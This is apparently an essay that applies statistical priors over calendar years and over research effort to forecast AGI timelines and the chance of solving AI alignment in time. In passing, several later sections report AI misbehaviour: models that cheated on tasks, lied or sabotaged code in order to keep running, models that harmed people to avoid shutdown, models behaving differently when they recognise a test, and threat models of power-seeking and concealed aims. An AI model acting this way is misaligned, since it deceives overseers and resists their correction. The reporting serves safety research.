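After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and v is the number of virtual successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial drops to 1/200. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/1,100, which Davidson finds far too pessimistic because 100 failures were not very surprising. With ten, it drops only to 1/110. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

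The first-trial probability affects the result most. Davidson estimated it for calendar years from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3,000; 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
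| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The evidence for the first class is a list of 11 advances that took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list makes such projects look easier than they are. Davidson lowered the cautious estimate to allow for this. The figure for conjectures comes from Bergal's work at AI Impacts and has the best data of the four, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300.

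The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 1945 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.1%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers the chance to 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. If Davidson instead weights each year by world population, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 168 modern years and the chance rises to 2.9%. This weighting is a rough way of counting researcher-years. Weighting by economic growth or technological progress gives similar results.

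### From 4% to 8%

With one virtual success, the chance that at least one of the next m trials succeeds, after n failures, is very nearly m/(N + n + m). For AGI, N is 300, n is the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 and m is the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. The forecast is therefore

16 / (300 + 80) = 4.2%.

This treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years. The reasoning starts from the research production function, in which the level of technology rises as a power of cumulative effort. If every 1% rise in that level has the same chance of producing AGI, then the chance is also constant for every 1% rise in cumulative effort. Percentages, like the doublings in Cotton-Barratt's model, suit someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the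 effort required.

In a field that grows steadily, the same number of these trials happens every year, and faster growth means more of them. Davidson set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by peer-reviewed papers, AI research was growing at about 11% a year. It therefore got through k times as many trials a year as a typical field, where k is the ratio of the two growth rates, or about 2.5. The forecast becomes

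16k / (300 + 80k) = 40 / 500 = 8%.

The chance of success only doubles, even though 2.5 times as many trials remain, because 2.5 times as many have already failed. The table shows how the size of the correction depends on the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability for a calendar year | AGI by 2036, counting years | AGI by 2036, counting researcher-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 16% | 1.3 |
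| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% | 1.5 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 7.9% | 1.9 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.2 |

These forecasts cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast the growth, as long as its rate is the same before and after 2020. Counting effort changed the forecast because AI research was growing faster than the fields that supplied the prior, so the correction is smaller if those fields grew faster. If they had grown at 8.6% a year, the high end of the range Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields, the correction would raise the central forecast only from 4.2% to 5.1%.

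Davidson's third version defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. It gave about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a much later start date. A weighted average of the three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

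### Objections, and forecasts since

One objection is that the first attempts at an invention usually have no chance of success. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, because they lacked the materials and the theory. The chance stays close to zero until the prerequisites exist, then climbs steeply. Davidson tested this with models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. The yearly chance starts much lower in these models, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because a forecaster who cannot tell how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one is left.

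Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) stresses that the framework relies heavily on the first-trial probability, which depends on a subjective choice of reference classes. It also restates several weaknesses that Davidson had listed. The framework leaves out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, and the judgements behind its inputs are too vague to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI.

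A reader of Davidson's announcement suspected that the framework counts the same failure twice. People may call AGI highly ambitious partly because 65 years of research had not produced it, and the framework then updates on those same years. Davidson replied that "highly ambitious" would have been a fair label in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all work, but conceded that knowing about the failure might have made the range too low. The reader also defended Laplace's rule, noting that participants at the 1956 Dartmouth conference were very optimistic. If we rule out AGI before 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and Davidson's central estimate falls to about 4%.

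Another reader suggested that a selection effect makes the years without AGI weaker evidence that it is hard to build. If AGI had arrived early and killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the years.

Davidson's forecast, which put the median date for AGI after 2100, was cautious even when it appeared. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge recalls that around 2020 the median forecast at Open Philanthropy, which published the report, was about 30 years away. Forecasters now expect much shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

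Davidson's researcher-year prior would have moved the other way. If AI research kept growing at 11% a year and AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 would be 25/500, or 5%, down from 8%. Each year without AGI lowers the prior's forecast, even if AI systems improve enormously that year. Davidson intended the prior as a starting point for people to update with the evidence it leaves out. Here, that evidence mattered far more than the choice between years and researcher-years.

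### Converting a time-based prior into an effort-based one

In a footnote, Kwa sketches a way to estimate α, the exponent of the Pareto prior, from the record of mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians have solved a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year while their number grew exponentially, so the returns to effort must be roughly logarithmic.

The exact relationship takes two steps. If cumulative effort grows at a steady rate g, then after t years E = E₀e^(gt), and so t = ln(E/E₀)/g. If the hazard h is constant, the chance that a problem is still open after t years is e^(−ht). Substituting for t gives

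e^(−ht) = (E/E₀)^(−h/g).

This is a Pareto prior over effort with α = h/g. If cumulative effort doubles every 16 years and about 1% of open conjectures are resolved each year, about 15% are resolved each time effort doubles.

| Growth of effort, g | Time for effort to double | α if h is 1% | Chance of success per doubling | α if h is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 0.50 | 29% | 0.30 |
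| 3% | 23 years | 0.33 | 21% | 0.20 |
| 4.3% | 16 years | 0.23 | 15% | 0.14 |
| 6% | 12 years | 0.17 | 11% | 0.10 |

The right growth rate depends on whether a conjecture kept its share of mathematicians' attention. For a problem that did, the 4.3% growth in the number of mathematicians gives α = 0.23. For an average conjecture, the 2.3% growth in mathematicians per conjecture gives α = 0.43. Famous problems probably kept their share better than most, so 0.23 suits them better.

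These values are well below 1, the exponent in Sevilla and Erdil's rule. A commenter on Davidson's announcement suggested applying the Doomsday argument to people instead of years. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, a random one of them should expect to be about one doubling from the end. The equivalent for conjectures is a Pareto prior over researcher-years with α = 1. The hazard would then equal the growth rate of effort, which is 4.3% a year, so mathematicians should have solved 4.3% of open conjectures a year, but the actual rate is about 1%.

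The conversion also removes the need for some of the most uncertain estimates. The formula uses only the ratio E/E₀, so a constant attention share cancels out, and the forecast is the same whether a problem has received 100 researcher-years or 100,000. Duplicated work also cancels out, because if useful effort is E^λ, it grows at λg and the exponent rises to h/(λg), which leaves the forecast unchanged. Davidson makes the same point in a footnote about the researcher-year trials.

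As long as effort keeps growing at the old rate, then, the time-based and effort-based priors give exactly the same forecast. They differ only when growth changes. Under the Pareto prior, the hazard in any year is

h(t) = α × (effort that year) / (total effort so far).

If mathematics stopped growing after a long period of growth at 4.3% a year, the hazard would fall from 1% to 0.5% over the next 23 years, as the total effort doubled. If the number of researchers suddenly grew fivefold, the hazard would jump to 5% and then decline unless the field kept growing.

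The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much work AI did in 2026. For 95 of Binder's 300 problems to be solved, cumulative effort on them must have risen to 2.1 times its earlier level if α is 0.5, or 5.1 times if α is 0.23. That is equivalent to roughly 60 to 100 years of work by all the mathematicians now active, done in about six months. The estimate applies a pattern seen during steady growth to a sudden jump, and AI systems may have succeeded by trying different ideas from people's. But it doesn't require guessing how many agent-hours equal a researcher-year.

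For young problems, the two priors differ even when the field grows steadily. Cumulative effort on a new problem starts from almost nothing, so at first it grows much faster than the field. With α at 0.23 and a field growing at 4.3% a year, a conjecture's hazard is 2.9% a year at 10 years old, 1.7% at 20 and 1.1% at 50. This may help explain why Hisano and Sornette's full list has surprisingly many short waits.

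A perhaps more natural assumption is that every researcher-year has the same chance of solving the problem, however many came before it. The hazard would then rise in proportion to the number of researchers. For a problem with a hazard of 1% today, in a field growing at 4.3% a year, the hazard would reach 8.6% in 50 years. The problem would have a 50% chance of being solved within 32 years and a 90% chance within 56, compared with 69 and 230 years if the hazard stayed constant.

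If each researcher-year had an equal chance of success, the hazard in 2020 would have been 13 times as high as in 1960. The historical record does not support such a steep rise, because Kang and colleagues found no trend towards shorter proof times, but a much smaller rise remains possible.

The Pareto prior can hold even if researchers stay equally productive on each problem. Suppose each problem has a fixed chance of being solved per researcher-year, and these chances vary widely between problems. Easy problems tend to be solved first, so a forecaster who can't tell how hard a problem is should lower the estimated chance for each further researcher-year as failures accumulate. If the chances follow a gamma distribution with shape α, the result is a Pareto prior with exponent α once the total effort is large. The number of virtual successes in Davidson's framework plays the same role as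 α, so the record of conjectures suggests setting it between about a quarter and a half when a trial is one researcher-year.

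## Whether counting effort changes forecasts of alignment progress

If alignment has the same constant hazard as famous conjectures, 1% a year, researchers have about a 10% chance of solving it in the next ten years. A Pareto prior over effort that fits the same conjectures gives 36% if its exponent α is 0.23, and 61% if α is 0.5. The growth rate of effort on alignment is the only fact about alignment used to calculate the two higher figures.

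### The source of the gap

Under the Pareto prior, the chance of a solution within T years is 1 − (E(T)/E₀)^(−α), where E₀ is the effort so far. If effort has grown steadily in both fields, this becomes

1 − e^(−hT × a/m),

where h is the hazard for conjectures, a is the growth rate of alignment effort and m is the growth rate of effort on conjectures. The time-based forecast is 1 − e^(−hT), so the two forecasts differ only by the ratio a/m.

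The count of safety staff grew by 21% a year, a continuous rate of 19%. If effort on conjectures grew by 4.3% a year, the rate behind α = 0.23, the ratio of the two rates is 4.4, and ten years of alignment research are equivalent to 44 years of mathematics. If effort on conjectures grew by only 2% a year, the rate behind α = 0.5, the ratio is 9.5. The 2% rate is slightly below even the 2.3% growth in mathematicians per conjecture, so 61% is close to an upper limit.

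As with conjectures, the effort total cancels out, so 3,600 researcher-years of past work give the same forecast as 27,000.

The table shows the chance of a solution within ten years at different growth rates for alignment staff. The first pair of columns assumes that staff numbers have always grown at the rate shown. The second pair assumes that they grew by 21% a year until now and will grow at the rate shown from now on.

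| Growth in staff per year | Always, α = 0.23 | Always, α = 0.5 | From now on, α = 0.23 | From now on, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 23% | 43% |
| 4.3% | 9% | 19% | 25% | 46% |
| 10% | 20% | 38% | 28% | 51% |
| 21% | 36% | 61% | 36% | 61% |
| 28% | 44% | 71% | 41% | 67% |
| 50% | 61% | 87% | 54% | 81% |

If alignment had always grown as fast as the reference field, there would be no gap. The forecast would be 9% both at 4.3% growth with α = 0.23 and at 2% growth with α = 0.5. But slower growth from now on would take time to close the gap. All the work on alignment so far equals only about five years of work at present staffing, so even if staffing stayed constant, the total would double in that time. If growth fell to 4.3% tomorrow, the hazard would decline from 4.4% a year to 2% over the next decade and approach 1% only after that.

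The right growth rate is uncertain. Staff in the same count grew by about 31% a year between 2020 and 2025, and using that rate would raise the forecast to 47% with α = 0.23. The number of safety papers at AI conferences roughly doubled each year over that period, but this can't continue for long, because another ten doublings would multiply the number of papers by about a thousand.

Duplicated work lowers the forecasts only if it is more common in alignment than in mathematics, because equal amounts cancel out. Soares's observation that adding alignment researchers doesn't speed up progress proportionally suggests that it may be. If useful effort in alignment grew only as the square root of total effort, while in mathematics it grew in proportion to the total, the forecasts would fall to 20% and 38%.

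Time-based priors also differ from each other. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, applied to the 25 years since 2001, gives a 29% chance of a solution within ten years, much closer to the effort-based figure than to 10%. Davidson's framework, with its central first-trial probability of 1/300, gives 3% if a trial is a year and about 10% if a trial is a 1% rise in effort. Counting effort with Davidson's reference classes therefore gives about the same forecast as counting years of work on conjectures.

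### If AI systems do the work

AI labour could make research effort grow much faster than the number of staff. If AI labour doubled cumulative effort every year, the chance of success each year would be 15% with α = 0.23 and 29% with α = 0.5. Over ten years, the chances would be 80% and 97%, but cumulative effort would have to grow a thousandfold.

AI contributed much less at the end of 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, mentions an informal poll in which the company's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This makes the tools worth as much to them as 11–33% more staff. A permanent gain of that size would raise the ten-year forecast from 36% to only 37–39%.

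AI has become more useful since then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that by November 2026 AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. If alignment research sped up as much and stayed at that level, the forecast would be 42% with α = 0.23. The 1.7 figure is for progress in capabilities, though, and alignment may benefit less. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that people will delegate less of it to AI, because researchers have already caught misaligned models sabotaging code for alignment work.

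A commenter on Leike's essay raises a problem that would remain even if the models behaved well. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or several closely related ones, did most of the research, the same errors of judgement would recur throughout the field, and nobody independent would be there to notice them. These errors could affect every choice about what to plot or which result looks interesting, and there would be too many such choices for people to check. A thousandfold rise in AI effort would then be worth much less than the same rise in human effort.

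### When effort would reach earlier totals

Forecasters who think alignment resembles an earlier project can estimate when total effort on alignment will match that project's total. If total effort grows 21% a year, it rises from E₀ to a target D in ln(D/E₀)/ln(1.21) years. For D, the table uses the middle of the range for steam-engine safety and for Apollo with the rocketry before it, and the top of the range for P versus NP. In the last two columns, E₀ is 10,000 researcher-years.

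| Target, in researcher-years | From 3,600 | From 10,000 | From 27,000 | Staff growth rises to 50% | Total doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 22,500 | 10 years | 4 years | Already passed | 3 years | 1 year |
| P versus NP, 60,000 | 15 years | 9 years | 4 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Apollo, 3.5 million | 36 years | 31 years | 26 years | 16 years | 8 years |

The starting total matters here, unlike in the Pareto forecast. It shifts every date by up to ten years, which is a large change for the steam-engine safety date but not for the Apollo date.

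If alignment research grew by 21% a year, it would match Apollo's total effort in 31 years. By then it would need about 670,000 people, more than the 400,000 who worked on Apollo at its peak. Growth could hardly continue at that rate for so long without AI labour. A problem of Apollo's size would therefore require either AI labour or a political decision like the one that created NASA.

Under the Pareto prior, with 10,000 researcher-years already spent and α = 0.23, there is a 17% chance that alignment needs no more work than steam-engine safety did and a 34% chance that it needs no more than 60,000 researcher-years. The chance that it needs more work than Apollo did is 26%, or 5% if α = 0.5.

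### Ten per cent done

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* judges that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if routine work is excluded. It argues that the field should aim to finish within about five years, before anyone builds AI much more capable than people. At about 20% growth a year, both staff and cumulative effort would be 2.5 times as large by then, which would bring alignment to 25% or 50% done. The paper therefore concludes that the field is not on track.

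The proposed remedy is to raise the field's growth rate from 21% to 50% a year. After five years, the field would have nearly eight times as many staff but only four times the cumulative effort, because most of the new people would arrive late. If progress is proportional to cumulative effort, alignment would go from 10% done to 40% in that time, or from 20% to 80%. The field would finish in about seven years instead of 12 if it is 10% done now, and in about five and a half instead of eight if it is 20% done.

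The post offers some evidence that annual growth of 50% is feasible. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and applications to a similar programme, MARS, doubled in eleven months. The author thinks money is scarcer than good candidates or mentors. Some technology start-ups grow by 50% a year or more for several years, though with a lot of inefficiency.

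Even partial progress could help, because researchers in a half-finished field could show governments exactly what remained dangerous and argue for a pause. But assuming that the remaining progress will be proportional to effort is optimistic if alignment ends, as the author expects, with a long stage like boiler inspection. The projection also depends on the 10% figure, which is a gut feeling. If the true figure were 3%, the same calculation would put completion 18 years away at the present growth rate.

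The projection and the Pareto prior use the same growth rate but make different assumptions about the total work required. If the work is 10% done, the whole job would take 100,000 researcher-years, and the projection gives no chance of success before that point. With α = 0.23, the prior gives a 42% chance of success by then, because it allows both for an early solution and for a much larger problem. The projection is the better choice for someone who trusts the 10% estimate, and the prior for someone who thinks nobody can judge how much work remains.

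### Differences between alignment and a conjecture

#### Work that may not carry over

Much past work may have no bearing on superhuman systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes how little of the difficult part researchers have met. At the start of 2024, Hubinger identified three ways in which training could produce a dangerously misaligned model:

- Learning to predict text could do it without any further training. Hubinger gave this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
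- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could bring out a misaligned character. Hubinger gave this 10–15%. It has happened, but so far such models have been easy to catch.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward a model for seeking power and hiding its aims. Hubinger gave this 20–25%, the highest of the three, but developers have done little training of that kind, so researchers have barely met it.

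If a constant share of alignment research is irrelevant, the Pareto forecast does not change, because the share cancels out. The objection matters only if the relevant part grows more slowly than the rest. Some people think that agent foundations and similar theory are what matters, and that part does grow more slowly. It adds up to about 300 researcher-years, and after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its technical programme, the staff count lists only eight people still working on agent foundations. At eight researcher-years a year, the chance of success within ten years is 5% with α = 0.23 and 11% with α = 0.5. On this view, counting effort gives about the same forecast as counting years.

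#### A missing concept

Alignment may need a new concept that hiring more researchers cannot produce. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* identifies controlling a superintelligence as the problem most likely to need one. The usual argument is that existing methods will fail once a system is clever enough to see through them, and that people aren't clever enough to invent better ones.

The post responds that a method of motivation can work even if its target understands it. People who know exactly how hormones make them love their families mostly go on loving them. But the post also admits a dangerous gap between this kind of analogy and a tested method. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field needs ways to turn more computing into better honesty, monitoring and obedience through many rounds of experiments, and that one clever idea won't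 be enough.

The record of conjectures includes problems that needed new concepts, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, and this is one reason α is so low. But mathematicians had decades to develop those concepts while their numbers grew slowly. Nobody knows whether a field that grows several times as fast would develop new concepts several times as fast. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the possibility that only time helps, with a 1% chance of a solution each year, and the possibility that effort helps as the Pareto prior implies, gets a 23% to 35% chance of a solution within ten years.

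#### Attempts that cannot be repeated

A mathematician who publishes a false proof can try again, but alignment researchers may get only one attempt with a superintelligent system, so success may also depend on developers applying a working method correctly the first time. If researchers had a 36% chance of finding such a method within ten years, and developers then had a 50% chance of applying it correctly on the first attempt, the chance of success would be 18%.

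Researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks this worry is out of date. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he argues that developers can fail many times and still recover, because progress is smooth, models improve slowly during training and a new model is too expensive to give anyone a sudden decisive advantage. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* adds that researchers can practise on weaker models. A model can attempt lying or blackmail with less than human intelligence, even if succeeding against people takes more. In November 2025 Anthropic deliberately trained a model badly, and it cheated on its tasks and would lie or sabotage code so it could continue.

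Such practice helps only if its lessons carry over to later problems. Hubinger expects that developers will eventually be unable to tell from a model's behaviour whether training has worked, so they will need to be confident in the method beforehand. He calls this "one-shotting alignment" and thinks that careful tests on deliberately misaligned models will provide the best evidence that a method works. If he is right, developers will get few useful attempts at the last problems, even though smooth progress gives them many attempts at the early ones.

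#### No moment of proof

AI safety is a matter of degree, unlike a conjecture, which stays open until somebody proves or refutes it. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, in effect suggested a possible finish line when he said, according to Transformer, that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards for risks such as nuclear accidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends strongly on how hard people try, and that international coordination and heavy investment could bring it down to 7%.

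A forecaster could apply the Pareto formula to the remaining risk instead of to the chance that the problem is still open. With α = 0.5, each doubling of effort would then cut the risk by 29%, and making a system a million times safer would take 40 doublings, or about 145 years at present growth. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because safety engineers can add several independent precautions whose benefits multiply. The history of proofs is therefore no guide to how quickly a partly safe system becomes very safe.

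#### A moving target

Alignment may get harder over time, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which did not get harder between 1859 and 2026. Windows on Theory reports that more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Developers still haven't solved dishonesty, cheating on tasks or attacks by malicious users, and they now also have to oversee large numbers of agents working together.

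Growth in the effort required offsets growth in actual effort. If the requirement rises by 10% a year while effort rises by 21%, the ratio of effort to requirement grows by only 10% a year, and the ten-year chances fall to 20% and 38%. If both rise by 21%, both chances are zero under the prior. The requirement cannot rise indefinitely if there is some level of alignment at which models reliably help to align their successors, but whether such a level exists is disputed.

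### Progress on current models

The main argument for optimism relies on evidence that these priors leave out. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied or cheated. Over the next six months, Anthropic's models improved in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

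Models might harm people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some examples and prompts to training to address this, and these fairly simple changes were enough to reduce the behaviour to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Models that recognise a test could behave well only while being tested, but Leike thinks this explains little of the improvement. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, the model became both less aware of them and better aligned.

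Earlier theoretical worries have also faded. Researchers once feared that they would have to specify human values by hand, or that an AI system would think in concepts no person could understand. Language models learn both values and concepts from human writing. According to the publication Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

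This kind of evidence can easily matter more than the choice of prior. A forecaster would need evidence about five times as likely if alignment will be solved within ten years as if it won't to move from the time-based 10% to the effort-based 36%, and evidence 15 times as likely to move from 10% to 61%. The forecaster would then have to judge whether the progress of 2025 was that much more likely if alignment is manageable.

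Leike and Hubinger take opposite tones in this debate, but they agree on why success so far might not show that the rest of alignment will be easy. Researchers can still read and understand what current models do, which Leike calls alignment "on easy mode", so they would probably succeed at this stage even if later stages turned out to be very hard. Leike's team also spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, and made little progress.

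Leike is optimistic mainly because people may be able to leave the job of aligning a superintelligence to a model. They would only need to build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Its work would be at a human level, so they could check it. The improvement in current models is stronger evidence for this plan than for alignment as a whole, because the plan depends on models only slightly more capable than today's. Hubinger supports automating the research but expects that the hard problems may arrive while the research still needs a lot of human work.

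### Compared with forecasts for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's new Superalignment team set a four-year deadline for aligning superintelligent systems. It planned to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and have it solve the rest of the problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). If cumulative effort grows 21% a year, the chance of success within four years is only 16% with α = 0.23. Even odds would require a twentyfold increase in cumulative effort, or a fourfold one with α = 0.5, so the deadline was reasonable only if AI did most of the work.

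Many forecasters now expect AI to outperform human experts soon. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the chance of this happening before 2028 at 35–65%. They also expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and think companies are not on track to align it. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, and thinks no current approach has better than even odds of controlling one.

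Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

To combine these dates with the priors, suppose that superhuman AI and a solution to alignment arrive independently, each at a constant hazard rate. The chance that the solution comes first is then its hazard rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

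| When superhuman AI arrives | Alignment first, at 1% a year | Alignment first, α = 0.23 | Alignment first, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds before 2028 (middle of the AI Futures Project's range) | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo gives more) | 3% | 12% | 22% |
| Even odds by 2040 (Erdil, for full automation) | 17% | 47% | 66% |

On the shorter timelines, alignment probably comes too late under either prior, so the case for slowing down hardly depends on which one is right. With Erdil's median, the choice of prior matters a great deal. Someone who counts years would put the odds at about five to one against solving alignment in time, while someone who counts effort would put them at roughly even or better.

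The two hazards are not really independent, because AI that speeds up research would bring both dates closer. If it sped up both kinds of research equally, the effort-based chances in the table would stay the same, but the time-based chance would fall because alignment would have fewer calendar years. Under an effort-based prior, it helps to move resources from capabilities research to alignment research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate their proposal with a company that cuts the share of its computing spent on making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share for safety and other research from 4% to 11%.

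They estimate that a cap of this kind, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they think that would most likely not be enough. If superhuman AI otherwise has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, a guaranteed extra year raises the chance that alignment comes first from 7% to 11% with α = 0.23, and from 14% to 21% with α = 0.5. At 1% a year, the chance rises by only one percentage point.

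Shorter delays would change the forecast less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. Under the effort-based priors, a two-month delay would add 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points to the forecast.

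Lifland thinks high confidence in alignment is many years away, and every version of the prior implies the same. If effort keeps growing at its present rate, reaching a 90% chance of success would take 24 years with α = 0.5, 52 years with α = 0.23 and 230 years with a 1% chance of success each year. If cumulative effort doubled every year, it would still take about seven to 14 years.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts two plans that use very different amounts of time. In the first, governments agree on a global pause that ideally lasts decades. If the chance of solving alignment were 1% a year, it would be 26% over 30 years. The effort-based estimates are 74% with α = 0.23 and 94% with α = 0.5, assuming the field keeps growing by 21% a year throughout the pause. If the field stayed at its present size, 30 years would add only as much effort as ten years of that growth, and the effort-based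 estimates would be 36% and 61%.

Under the second plan, the race continues, and the leading companies use a lead of perhaps two to six months to work on alignment with AI that is nearly superintelligent. If research effort grows at its ordinary rate, six months give a 0.5% to 5% chance of success. For even odds, AI would have to add almost 190,000 researcher-years to the 10,000 so far within those six months if α = 0.23, or 30,000 if α = 0.5. Even if the companies had enough computing power, the plan could fail because some steps must happen in order.

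Decisions about recruitment depend more directly on the choice of prior. Raising the annual growth of alignment staff from 21% to 50% would increase the chance of success within five years from 20% to 28% with α = 0.23, and from 38% to 51% with α = 0.5. This would help as much as a delay of about two and a half years. Under a purely time-based prior, the added staff would not change the chance of success.
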